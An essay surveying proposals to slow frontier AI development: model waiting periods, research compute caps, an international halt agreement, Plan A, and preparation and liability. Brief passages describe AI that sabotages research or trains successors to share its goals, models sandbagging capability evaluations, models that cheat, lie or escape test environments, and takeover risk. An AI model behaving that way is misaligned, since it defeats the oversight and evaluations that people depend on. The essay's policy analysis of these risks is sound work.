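The limit also has a larger effect as development cycles get shorter. In the fifth cycle, the company would finish its next model in 53 days, before the newest model's 60-day wait ended, so the newest model would play no part in building its successor. The AI Futures Project likes this property because the policy has its largest effect if progress is very fast, which is when the project thinks the risk is greatest.

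A model that takes part in AI research may be able to sabotage it or train the next model to share its own aims. Besides delaying that opportunity, the waiting period gives evaluators a couple of months to look for such tendencies. But it doesn't oblige anyone to act on what they find, and the quoted passage doesn't bar the model from building its successor alone once the period ends. Amodei presents the waiting period as a way to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but on its own it would only slow the process down.

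### Caps on research compute

A compute cap lets companies use their best models for research but gives them fewer chips to do it with. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's current version of such a cap, which starts with a set of accounts.

The company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who or what started it, the type of chip, the time and the data. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, because new chips do more work per hour than old ones. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs by purpose. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle, including spare machines and new racks that it hasn't yet switched on.

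Customers' jobs are the easiest to identify because they arrive through customers' accounts. But if the company later trains on the outputs of those jobs, it has to count the jobs' compute as capability work. Running models for its own staff counts as capability or safety work, depending on what the staff use them for.

Anything that makes models more capable to any degree goes on the capability side, even if it also makes them safer. That covers experiments with algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training stronger models, and running AI agents that help with any of this. Dean and Larsen illustrate what a cap would do with an example company:

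| Use of compute | Before the cap | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer work reused in training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company would publish its allocation, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it.

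The August proposal set minimums instead of a maximum like this one. It would have required companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers would amount to a pause, though human engineers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and companies could stockpile data for later.

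Regulators would set the share by trial and error. Auditors would measure the capabilities of companies' models, including unreleased ones, and regulators would tighten or loosen the limit depending on how fast those capabilities were rising. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and by having AI systems review the company's research for signs that it had done so. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* gives another reason for adjustable limits, which is that nobody can tell in advance when extra time will be most valuable. A pause might come at the wrong moment, so the essay favors caps that rise at a variable rate or taxes whose rate can change.

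A percentage cap sets research compute back once but does not slow its later growth. Suppose a company's total compute triples every year. Cutting the research share from 66 to 20 percent would return research compute to its level about 13 months earlier, and it would then grow as fast as before. The company could also raise its research limit by buying more chips and finding more customers.

This helps explain why most of the delay from a constant cap comes early. The AI Futures Project concedes that this is poor timing, since a slowdown is more useful later, when the risks are higher and the models can help with safety research. The exception is when companies can't protect their models from theft, because spending more time at lower capability levels means that any stolen models are less capable.

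A waiting period slows progress less at first and more later, so it complements a cap on research compute. This is the main reason elifland and romeo would combine the two if politics allowed. If they had to choose one, they rate caps as similarly good or slightly better, but the difference is small enough that they would back whichever is more feasible. They report that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger disagrees and would rather block the internal use of models than reallocate compute.

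### What counts as a better model, and what counts as safety work

Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" sets no numerical threshold. A low threshold would make every routine update start a new waiting period, while a high one would let a company split a large advance into small ones. If the law covers only models that score at least 3 points higher on a capability index than their predecessors, a company that trains a model 2 points better every month could gain 24 points in a year without ever having to wait. The law could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period, so that the second update would count as a 4-point gain.

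It would still need a way to measure model capability. Pachocki suggests perplexity, but that largely misses the gains from reinforcement learning. An index of many benchmarks captures more of those gains but is easier to game.

The nine-month rule avoids the measurement problem, because an inspector only needs to check when a model finished training. But it would keep a harmless repair to an old model out of research for nine months. The definition from elifland and romeo would let a company use any model no more capable than those it had trained a set number of months before. That allows the repair but brings back the need to measure capability.

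Someone also has to decide which uses count as AI research. This can be unclear, for example when an engineer asks a model to fix a program that handles both customer requests and training jobs. Auditors would have to look at what the model was doing, which the AI Futures Project thinks is "doable with some iteration". The project would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

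Safety research is the most tempting exemption to abuse, and much of the abuse would not be dishonest, because some safety research also improves capabilities. Training a model to admit when it is unsure, for example, makes it both safer and a better research assistant. The proposal that the AI Futures Project modeled in August would have let companies spend only 5 percent of their compute on capability research, with 25 percent set aside for safety. The project assumed that the safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent spent on them directly, which would have doubled the effective amount of capability research.

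Dean and Larsen's main defense against relabeling is to count mixed work as capability work. Companies would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the exempt category, which makes it risky to relabel a large project. But counting mixed work as capability work puts some valuable safety research under the cap, where it competes for chips with work that makes money.

The August proposal would discourage misuse by making companies publish the results and most of the code from their protected safety research. A company that used the allowance to improve its products would pay for the compute and give its rivals the benefits. The safety research requirement would start at about 5 percent of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and rise once the rules seemed to work. But a company that doesn't want to reveal its latest methods will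 run its safety experiments on older models, and may then learn less about the models that matter.

Publication looks like the stronger of the two protections against relabeling, because it removes the motive and doesn't depend on a reviewer noticing it. It works less well for a waiting period, which by definition applies to the company's newest model.

### How much time the limits would buy

Lifland has estimated how far waiting periods would push back two milestones: AI that matches top human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

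| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians from wide distributions. The estimates for 60 to 90 days assume the limit starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland himself calls generous. Amodei's version would cover only significantly better models. The figures for 14 days assume the limit applies throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

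Anthropic's six-week delay to a pretraining run gains much less time, a median of two to three days in the model, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The gain is small because research continues during the delay, so the run starts with better methods.

A cap has a much larger effect in the project's modeling. In the post that introduced the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

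All of these estimates come from one organization, which wants a slowdown, so independent modeling would be valuable. The estimates also cover only dates, not whether anyone uses the extra weeks well or whether evaluators catch a treacherous model before it starts work on its successor.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a rival model, in which better algorithms come from compute spent on experiments. In this model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete. The model rules out a runaway loop driven by software alone. If it is right, cuts to compute would slow progress a great deal, while waiting periods would have very little effect, because progress depends on compute rather than on AI researchers' labor. METR's findings at Anthropic count against the assumption that this labor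 doesn't drive progress, but they don't show how far a software-driven loop will go.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14-day wait nearly worthless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from a system that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six waits would add 84 days, and even that assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that none is stored up for afterward. He also suspects that fewer than six generations remain.

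He is right that his assumptions make the policy look better than it is. Anthropic's researchers will go on working with the previous model, so in the example above each 14-day wait would delay research by less than five days, and six of them by about four weeks. That happens to match Lifland's estimate for white-collar work, though the speeds in the example are invented. Lifland still calls the commitment "non-negligible", partly because it gives a company practice in pacing. He and Häggström disagree more about what to compare the 14 days with than about the number of days. Lifland compares them with no waiting period, while Häggström compares them with stopping, which he believes a company on course to destroy the world must do whatever its rivals do. Häggström also faults Amodei for not adopting even the 60 to 90 days unilaterally.

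A 14-day waiting period slows development by an almost negligible amount. Its value as an experiment depends on what Anthropic reports afterward about which models the wait covered, which uses Anthropic had to debate, and how much research slowed.

An economist has also questioned whether the compute should come from research. Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. Moving chips from customers to safety research doesn't change when any capability arrives. In the baseline, this shift lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent under full-speed development to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the starting risk is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. Dean and Larsen's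 example company does the reverse, giving most of the chips it frees to customers.

Gan's regulator, however, has to meet a deadline for every capability milestone, so it can't choose a slowdown of many years. The result also depends on extra safety compute producing knowledge that lowers the risk, and a company would still have to prove that the work it counts as safety research qualifies. Even if both conditions were met, the policy would leave a 51 percent chance of catastrophe, so the result is a poor reason to rule out slowing development as well.

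Nobody at the AI Futures Project claims that standing limits are enough. Lifland wants a waiting period longer than 90 days. Larsen and Dean think even the year gained from a 15 percent cap on research compute would most likely fail to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up a more durable regime. A limit that binds only American companies would also use up part of their lead over China, though probably not all of it, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*.

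## An international halt until safety is shown

The durable regime that Larsen and Dean want governments to set up could be a halt agreed between states, under which no one could make frontier AI more capable until researchers had shown that they could do so safely. This halt needs no trigger, because its advocates think developers are already too close to the danger to wait for one.

### Why stop before the next threshold

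The fullest case for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. They say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, a risk that no other industry would be allowed to take. Nobody knows how to align AI that is much smarter than people, and companies haven't solved far easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models still cheat on tasks and lie. Since nobody can say how long a solution will take, Scher and colleagues want states to prepare for a halt that could last decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but still not be enough.

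No country's lead is that long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused and no one else did, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Lifland likewise concludes from the size of the American lead that a long enough slowdown probably requires an international agreement.

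A model might also cross a threshold before governments can act, because no one can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. Once a developer has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models. A model that can do AI research is even harder to contain, because it can find algorithms that need fewer chips. While governments wait, chips can also spread and states can build secret data centers.

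The weakest part of this case is the claim about how hard alignment is, which Scher and colleagues say they don't fully defend. The 10 percent figure is a summary of opinions, not a measurement. If AI systems could do the safety research, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that systems able to do that work may be neither aligned nor controllable, and that no company has published a detailed plan for it. The approach could still work, but these are good reasons not to rely on it entirely.

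The argument about timing has since become a problem for their own proposal. They judged that their agreement would work if states adopted it in 2025. But it mainly controls training, and they warned that AI able to automate much of AI development would require more invasive controls on running models. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is close to this point, if not already past it.

### The draft agreement

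Article I obliges each state that joins to prevent the development of superintelligence in its territory, along with any activity that "materially" advances toward it. The first article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the draft's models, only commits nuclear powers not to hand over their weapons or help others get them. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining that treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think even one such failure with superintelligence would be unacceptable.

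Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft relies on a presumption. Anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and officials don't have to prove intent or danger. The limits are:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | Free |
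| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

These limits are far below the frontier. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was only near the frontier in 2025, took about four times the maximum compute. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized AI such as self-driving cars.

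Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip rule would affect few individuals. At half their peak speed, they would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of the permitted size would be nearly useless for a prohibited run. But they would pass 10²² operations in about two weeks, so the chip limit would do little to stop a developer from carrying out a medium-sized run without approval. The draft also counts machines as one cluster if they share a building or a fast connection, so a developer can't escape the rule by linking many small clusters.

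Limits on compute would gradually stop working if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² FLOP what takes 10²⁴ today, and would no longer need approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

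The draft therefore bans research that advances toward superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Approved training runs may use only whitelisted techniques. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and chip monitoring.

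Under Article III, the United States and China run the agreement through an Executive Council, which can later admit other members. A technical body tracks chips, checks how owners use them and proposes changes to the rules. Its director-general can immediately change the training limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of banned research if waiting would be a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and council decisions need consensus. The consensus rule gives the halt some stability because neither country could relax it alone. It also lets either country block a tighter limit that new algorithms have made necessary, so the agreement could fail even if no member formally withdrew.

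States that stay outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every state, with sanctions for those that hold out. If an outsider tries to build superintelligence anyway, members could also use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the attempt, a phrase broad enough to cover sabotage and presumably military force. The halt would end after, for example, years of demonstrated success in alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful technology, hurt financial markets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse, though they think a race to superintelligence carries more risk of authoritarian rule.

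### Plan A

The AI Futures Project would let AI become much more capable before stopping it. Its *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario, called Plan A, that the group recommends rather than predicts. In it, American and Chinese leaders act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group's researchers think people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), which reported the plan's release that July.

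In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 US election and an international agreement follows in 2029. From 2030 to 2035, governments hold AI at the level of top human experts. A formal pause then lasts until 2040 while researchers work on alignment and safety. Companies keep using AI throughout, and by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans do paid work, so Plan A is slow only compared with an unrestricted race.

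The blog Planned Obsolescence describes Plan A as an arms control deal under which neither country has to worry that the other will cut corners and race ahead. In *Introducing Plan A*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, calls joint regulation of AI the plan's linchpin.

Plan A would let AI reach expert level, which would give safety researchers better help and voters a reason to keep supporting the deal. But a system that matches top experts can also do AI research, and Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds one. Under Plan A, inspectors would have to check what running systems are doing, and a government that broke the deal would start much closer to superintelligence. Plan A probably has better political prospects than the MIRI draft, but it leaves a smaller margin for error.

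### Building the off switch first

States could also agree on the means of stopping before they agree to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI report (Barnett and Scher, 2025), proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to monitor dangerous AI work everywhere and restrict it on demand. A worldwide halt would follow when there was political will for it. The report compares this path with three others: an American government project to build advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects.

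| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rated the risk in each scenario using their own judgment. They list difficulty of implementation as a drawback of the first path, but the ratings don't reflect it. A plan that would be very safe if states adopted it would look just as good in this table even if they almost certainly wouldn't adopt it.

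The switch appeals to more people than an immediate halt, because someone who doubts that AI will escape human control may still want the switch as protection against terrorism. But someone has to decide when to use it, which brings back the risk of acting too late. The later MIRI draft also offers a staged route that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. So the two proposals would begin with similar work and differ mainly in whether governments commit to the halt in advance.

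### Pausing first and negotiating afterward

In December 2026, Lifland described the strategy that the AI Futures Project now favors. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or the MIRI agreement, which the group calls Plan S. American companies would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race, and they would go as slowly as they could without losing to China. Meanwhile, the United States would look for ways to slow China down.

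Every month of pause shortens the lead that the fallback depends on. If the lead is about six months, American negotiators would have to decide within that time whether China was stalling or negotiating in good faith, and a Chinese government that wanted to catch up would have good reason to keep them unsure. Lifland would presumably answer that the lead is too short to make superintelligence safe anyway, so it is best used for a chance at an agreement. Amodei, who wants democracies to stay ahead, would not give up the lead for that chance.

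### Whether anyone should stop alone

Alexander supports Plan A but objects to stopping without an agreement. In the autumn of 2026 he coined the name SURA, short for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", for a position that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full. It holds that companies worried about alignment must stop even if their rivals won't, that their worried employees should quit, and that a worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others keep racing.

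According to thezvi's summary, Alexander thinks that a global pause probably won't happen, that much of humanity's chance then rests on a fallback he calls Plan C, and that SURA would ruin that plan. In Plan C, as the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, the careful companies race ahead and widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the careless companies catch up. If the careful companies stop now, nobody will have a lead to use for safety work.

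thezvi grants that a pause is the best outcome but an unlikely one, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He denies that it settles what any one person or company should do. If every careful company stopped, Plan C would suffer, but he thinks that reasonable amounts of stopping and public warning would help bring about a pause and might even help Plan C. He also expects companies to carry out Plan C badly, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would build the dangerous system anyway.

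Vitalik objects that Plan C is in effect the same as an openly nationalist race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build something dangerous before the bad side can. If every group that trusted itself did this, they would all race.

Alexander answered that a mutual pause is his first choice and a pause among the careful companies his second. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him comparing a unilateral stop to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace instead compares joining the race to citizens raising a militia to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can, and promising to restore democracy afterward. Alexander's examples fit if the careful company's AI would probably be safe, but Pace's is the better comparison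 if that AI would probably be as lethal as anyone else's.

Whether a careful company should stop depends partly on how likely a good outcome is without an international agreement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement has a 10 percent chance of happening and would give a 95 percent chance of a good outcome. Without one, the chance of a good outcome is 75 percent if the careful company wins the race and 65 percent if a careless one does. Stopping is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of an agreement by more than 30 percentage points. If the chances without an agreement are instead 20 and 10 percent, a rise of 11 points is enough. Stopping gives up the same ten-point advantage in both cases, but an agreement improves the outlook far more in the second.

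Alexander, an optimist on this scale, gives a very good version of Plan C at least a 90 percent chance of working, in an exchange that thezvi reproduces. He got the remaining risk, at most 10 percent, by taking a little less than half of his overall 25 percent estimate of catastrophe, so his estimate for Plan C isn't independent evidence about it. That risk is also about the level that Scher and colleagues consider intolerable.

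A company can avoid part of this dilemma by pausing conditionally. Irving (2026) proposes in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that a company stop its frontier training runs, move its researchers to alignment and product work, and resume if its rivals don't follow. Alexander's argument is much weaker against this version, because the company gives up only part of its lead and keeps its staff. The company still has to judge whether its rivals are following, and Irving notes that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

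### What Washington and Beijing would have to accept

The proposals need very different things from the two governments:

| Proposal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Gives up its lead and shares control of the rules | Accepts the same limits, with inspectors at its chips |
| Plan A | Regulates AI jointly with China from 2029 | Regulates AI jointly with the United States from 2029 |
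| Off Switch and Halt | Builds the means to stop before agreeing to stop | Does the same |
| Pause, then negotiate | Stops before China promises anything | Agrees to a deal instead of using the pause to catch up |
| Plan C | Need not agree to anything | Need not agree to anything |

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They think leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger. Before his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said only that humans must always keep AI under control.

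The summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue meant only to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The two governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

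In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China had begun their AI dialogue and were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before the channel can work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks a likely example is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. The channel could serve as one of the confidence-building measures at the start of MIRI's staged plan, but it would not show either government how fast the other's models are improving.

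Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each government therefore still sees something to gain from racing, and would have to fear superintelligence more than losing the race before it agreed to a halt.

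## The case for preparing without slowing, and the case against slowing

Governments that won't agree to a halt could still build the means to restrict AI development and hold them in reserve. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends this to US policymakers, and wants preparations that would be worth having even if AI development were never restricted. Barnett and Scher also wanted to build the means first, but they expected governments to go on to use them.

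### Preparing without restricting

IFP finds stronger evidence that companies are automating AI research than that doing so is dangerous. In one experiment on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 percent. It is less clear that automation is speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's benchmarks show its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no speedup as of August. METR's November findings at Anthropic are evidence against Epoch's result. Fist and Khan of IFP write that if compute runs short or research effort brings diminishing returns, even full automation might do no more than keep progress at its current rate.

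In IFP's version of pacing, experts first specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crosses a threshold, the government encourages it to move chips and staff out of that research. The company could use them instead to run existing models for customers, build new applications, or make further automation safer, either by improving the models or by strengthening society's defenses against threats such as engineered viruses.

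AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today. IFP mainly wants to prevent daily jumps as large as the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos. Dean and Larsen's compute cap would also send most of the freed chips to customers, but it would apply from the start.

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they aren't certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They therefore recommend only measures that meet five criteria:

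- They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up.
- They cost little or bring clear benefits even if the danger never appears.
- They don't systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

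A ban on new data centers fails these criteria because it would also hold back useful applications of AI. A standing cap on research compute looks hard to justify because it would impose the same burden even if automated research turned out to be harmless. Voluntary pauses also do badly because they penalize the companies that keep their word.

A few of the 23 recommendations concern when a restriction would start. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would write guidelines in advance. These would set thresholds for unacceptable risk, state how much human oversight automated research needs, and explain how to move people and chips while keeping companies commercially viable. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year, a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, and the power to station staff inside AI companies. Commerce would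 lead the government's work on frontier AI, and intelligence agencies would watch for dangerous progress in China.

IFP also wants companies to publish figures on how far they have automated their research, such as how often humans review the AI's work and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage risks and to report incidents, but IFP would leave these figures voluntary. This is a problem because officials would need the figures to tell whether a company had crossed a threshold. CAISI's staff might get them from inside the companies if they had a right to see them.

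Under IFP's plan, crossing a threshold would "trigger consideration" of moving resources but wouldn't restrict anything by itself. IFP also doesn't ask the government or companies to commit to following the guidelines. The plan therefore assumes that officials will have time to consider, decide and act after the warning comes, though IFP itself says capabilities could accelerate with little warning. The case for waiting would be considerably weaker after another finding as late as METR's at Anthropic, and stronger if evaluators identified dangerous automation months ahead.

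Preparation is still easier to defend than any of the limits. Even people who want a cap or a halt need competent officials and agreed measurements, so they can support preparation while objecting to delaying the limit.

### Leicht's three kinds of pacing

Leicht expects politicians to try to slow AI soon, whether or not anyone has prepared. If they have no careful method ready, he thinks they will shut down a company or two, or simply tell chief executives that recursive self-improvement is banned. The government's abrupt holds on finished models in the summer of 2026 are some evidence for this. But the Hugging Face incident hasn't led to any federal limit on the pace of development.

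Leicht distinguishes three methods of pacing AI development. Input limits reduce the resources that go into it, as a research compute cap does. Safety gates stop further development until a company meets a safety standard. Speed limits allow only a set amount of progress at a time. Amodei's waiting period restricts how a company does research and sets no maximum on its progress, though he calls it a speed limit. Leicht thinks lasting pacing would need all three methods in sequence.

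Input limits are the most popular of these because they are easy to measure and agree to. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift compute from research to serving customers. Leicht says cynics will notice that Meta is better at deploying products than at making breakthroughs, so the shift might hurt Meta less than it would hurt its rivals. He thinks input limits are also fairly easy to game.

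Leicht separates pacing from safety regulation, which changes who might support pacing. Someone can oppose burdensome safety standards and still want slower progress, so that people defending computer networks can keep up. He thinks pacing could suit even techno-optimists, because their worst case is a government that panics and takes AI away from Silicon Valley. That is most likely if AI gets too far ahead of the institutions around it.

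Leicht opposes a full halt in his March 2026 post "Press Play To Continue", subtitled "'Pausing AI' is bad policy and worse politics", on his blog *Threading the Needle*. As a critic summarizes it in *contra leicht on ai pauses*, the post argues that AI is currently developing under unusually good conditions, with little overhang, power spread among several developers, and liberal democracies in control of the supply chain. On this argument, a halt would replace these conditions with new ones that would probably be worse.

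*contra leicht on ai pauses* objects that a pause provides time to improve the situation rather than replacing it with a random new one. In a comment on it, Leicht called this objection fair and admitted that he hadn't developed the point well. But he doubts that today's financial and corporate arrangements would survive a halt, even if people could keep running today's models.

The dispute is over whether a halt would help safety researchers more than the worse conditions afterward would hurt everyone. If a leading company stopped for a year and kept its investors, staff and lead, that would be good evidence against Leicht's argument. OpenAI's pause of its biggest training run in 2026 lasted only a few weeks, which is too short to test it. His argument is weaker against a slowdown in which companies keep earning money from existing models.

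### The race with China

Trump opposes slowing because the United States is ahead of China and he wants "to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Someone can accept this argument and still think AI is dangerous. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, compared the situation to the nuclear arms race and told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too.

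Trump's argument depends on China continuing at much the same speed while American companies slow down. ChinaTalk disputes this, because Chinese companies make part of their progress by following American ones. If Chinese progress slowed too, his argument would be much weaker. He also assumes that the country with the best AI can control it. A lead is worth less if the models escape their test environments instead of following instructions, and a few more incidents like the one at Hugging Face would weaken the case for hurrying to keep it.

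Trump also said that "very negative forces" were behind the growing opposition to AI. Even if this accusation about motive were true, it wouldn't show that China would catch up.

The Chinese government's stated objection is mostly about motive as well. It said the appeals for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the appeals as an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". On consequences, the foreign ministry argues that confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI.

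Amodei's essay gives Beijing a basis for its suspicion, since it called a Chinese lead a "grave danger" and urged tighter control of chips. IFP's plan is open to the same complaint because it would strengthen American export controls to extend the US lead while asking the two governments to write guidelines together. The charge of containment would be harder to defend if the US slowed its own development without adding export controls.

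Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that China's refusal is permanent. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), he attributes it to geopolitics and says it may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

### Letting the companies slow themselves

David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers and is a former White House AI czar, doesn't oppose slowing itself. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* reports that he told Amodei and Altman in September to "go ahead" and slow down, because their companies set the frontier and don't need new regulation to slow it.

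That is true of a company acting alone, but Rodriguez argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that fear of losing ground to rivals keeps each company from going first. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, Sacks is asking companies to give up a lot. Sacks's advice would look better if one company slowed and its rivals followed.

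Companies that slow down together face the antitrust problem again. Sacks wants them just to promise that they won't build superintelligence. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a joint promise could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and existing exemptions give only partial protection. Leicht adds that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating. The companies may therefore need the federal government's permission even to make a joint promise.

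Sacks's objection to regulation is mainly about delay. In August he called a proposed body for testing and approving models before release a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licenses. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said the agencies that approve drugs and aircraft take years, and that China would win in that time. Government holds on AI models in the summer of 2026 lasted weeks, though officials were handling only a few models. An agency that could still finish within weeks under a full caseload would meet his objection. The objection also doesn't apply to a waiting period or a compute cap, since neither requires a company to queue for a test.

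He also thinks people exaggerate the danger. In May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries, but said there was "simply no evidence" for the level of alarm. In September 2026 he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) that "this is becoming a panic". By then the Hugging Face incident had provided some of the evidence he had said was missing, though it doesn't show that people are about to lose control of AI permanently. Several generations of stronger models without a serious incident would support his view.

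### Whether liability is enough

Sacks argues that companies already have good reason to be careful. They face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. He says that after Hugging Face, trading some power for reliability makes business sense.

Liability works by making the company pay for the harm it causes, so that preventing harm saves it money. But a company can't pay out more than it has. If an accident has probability p and would cause harm H, and the company's assets are worth A, then:

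company's expected loss = p × min(H, A)

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion considers a training run with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion because it can't lose more than it is worth, so it has far too little reason to spend money on prevention. Liability therefore suits ordinary accidents much better than catastrophes. It also requires that victims can trace the harm to the company and that courts still function afterward.

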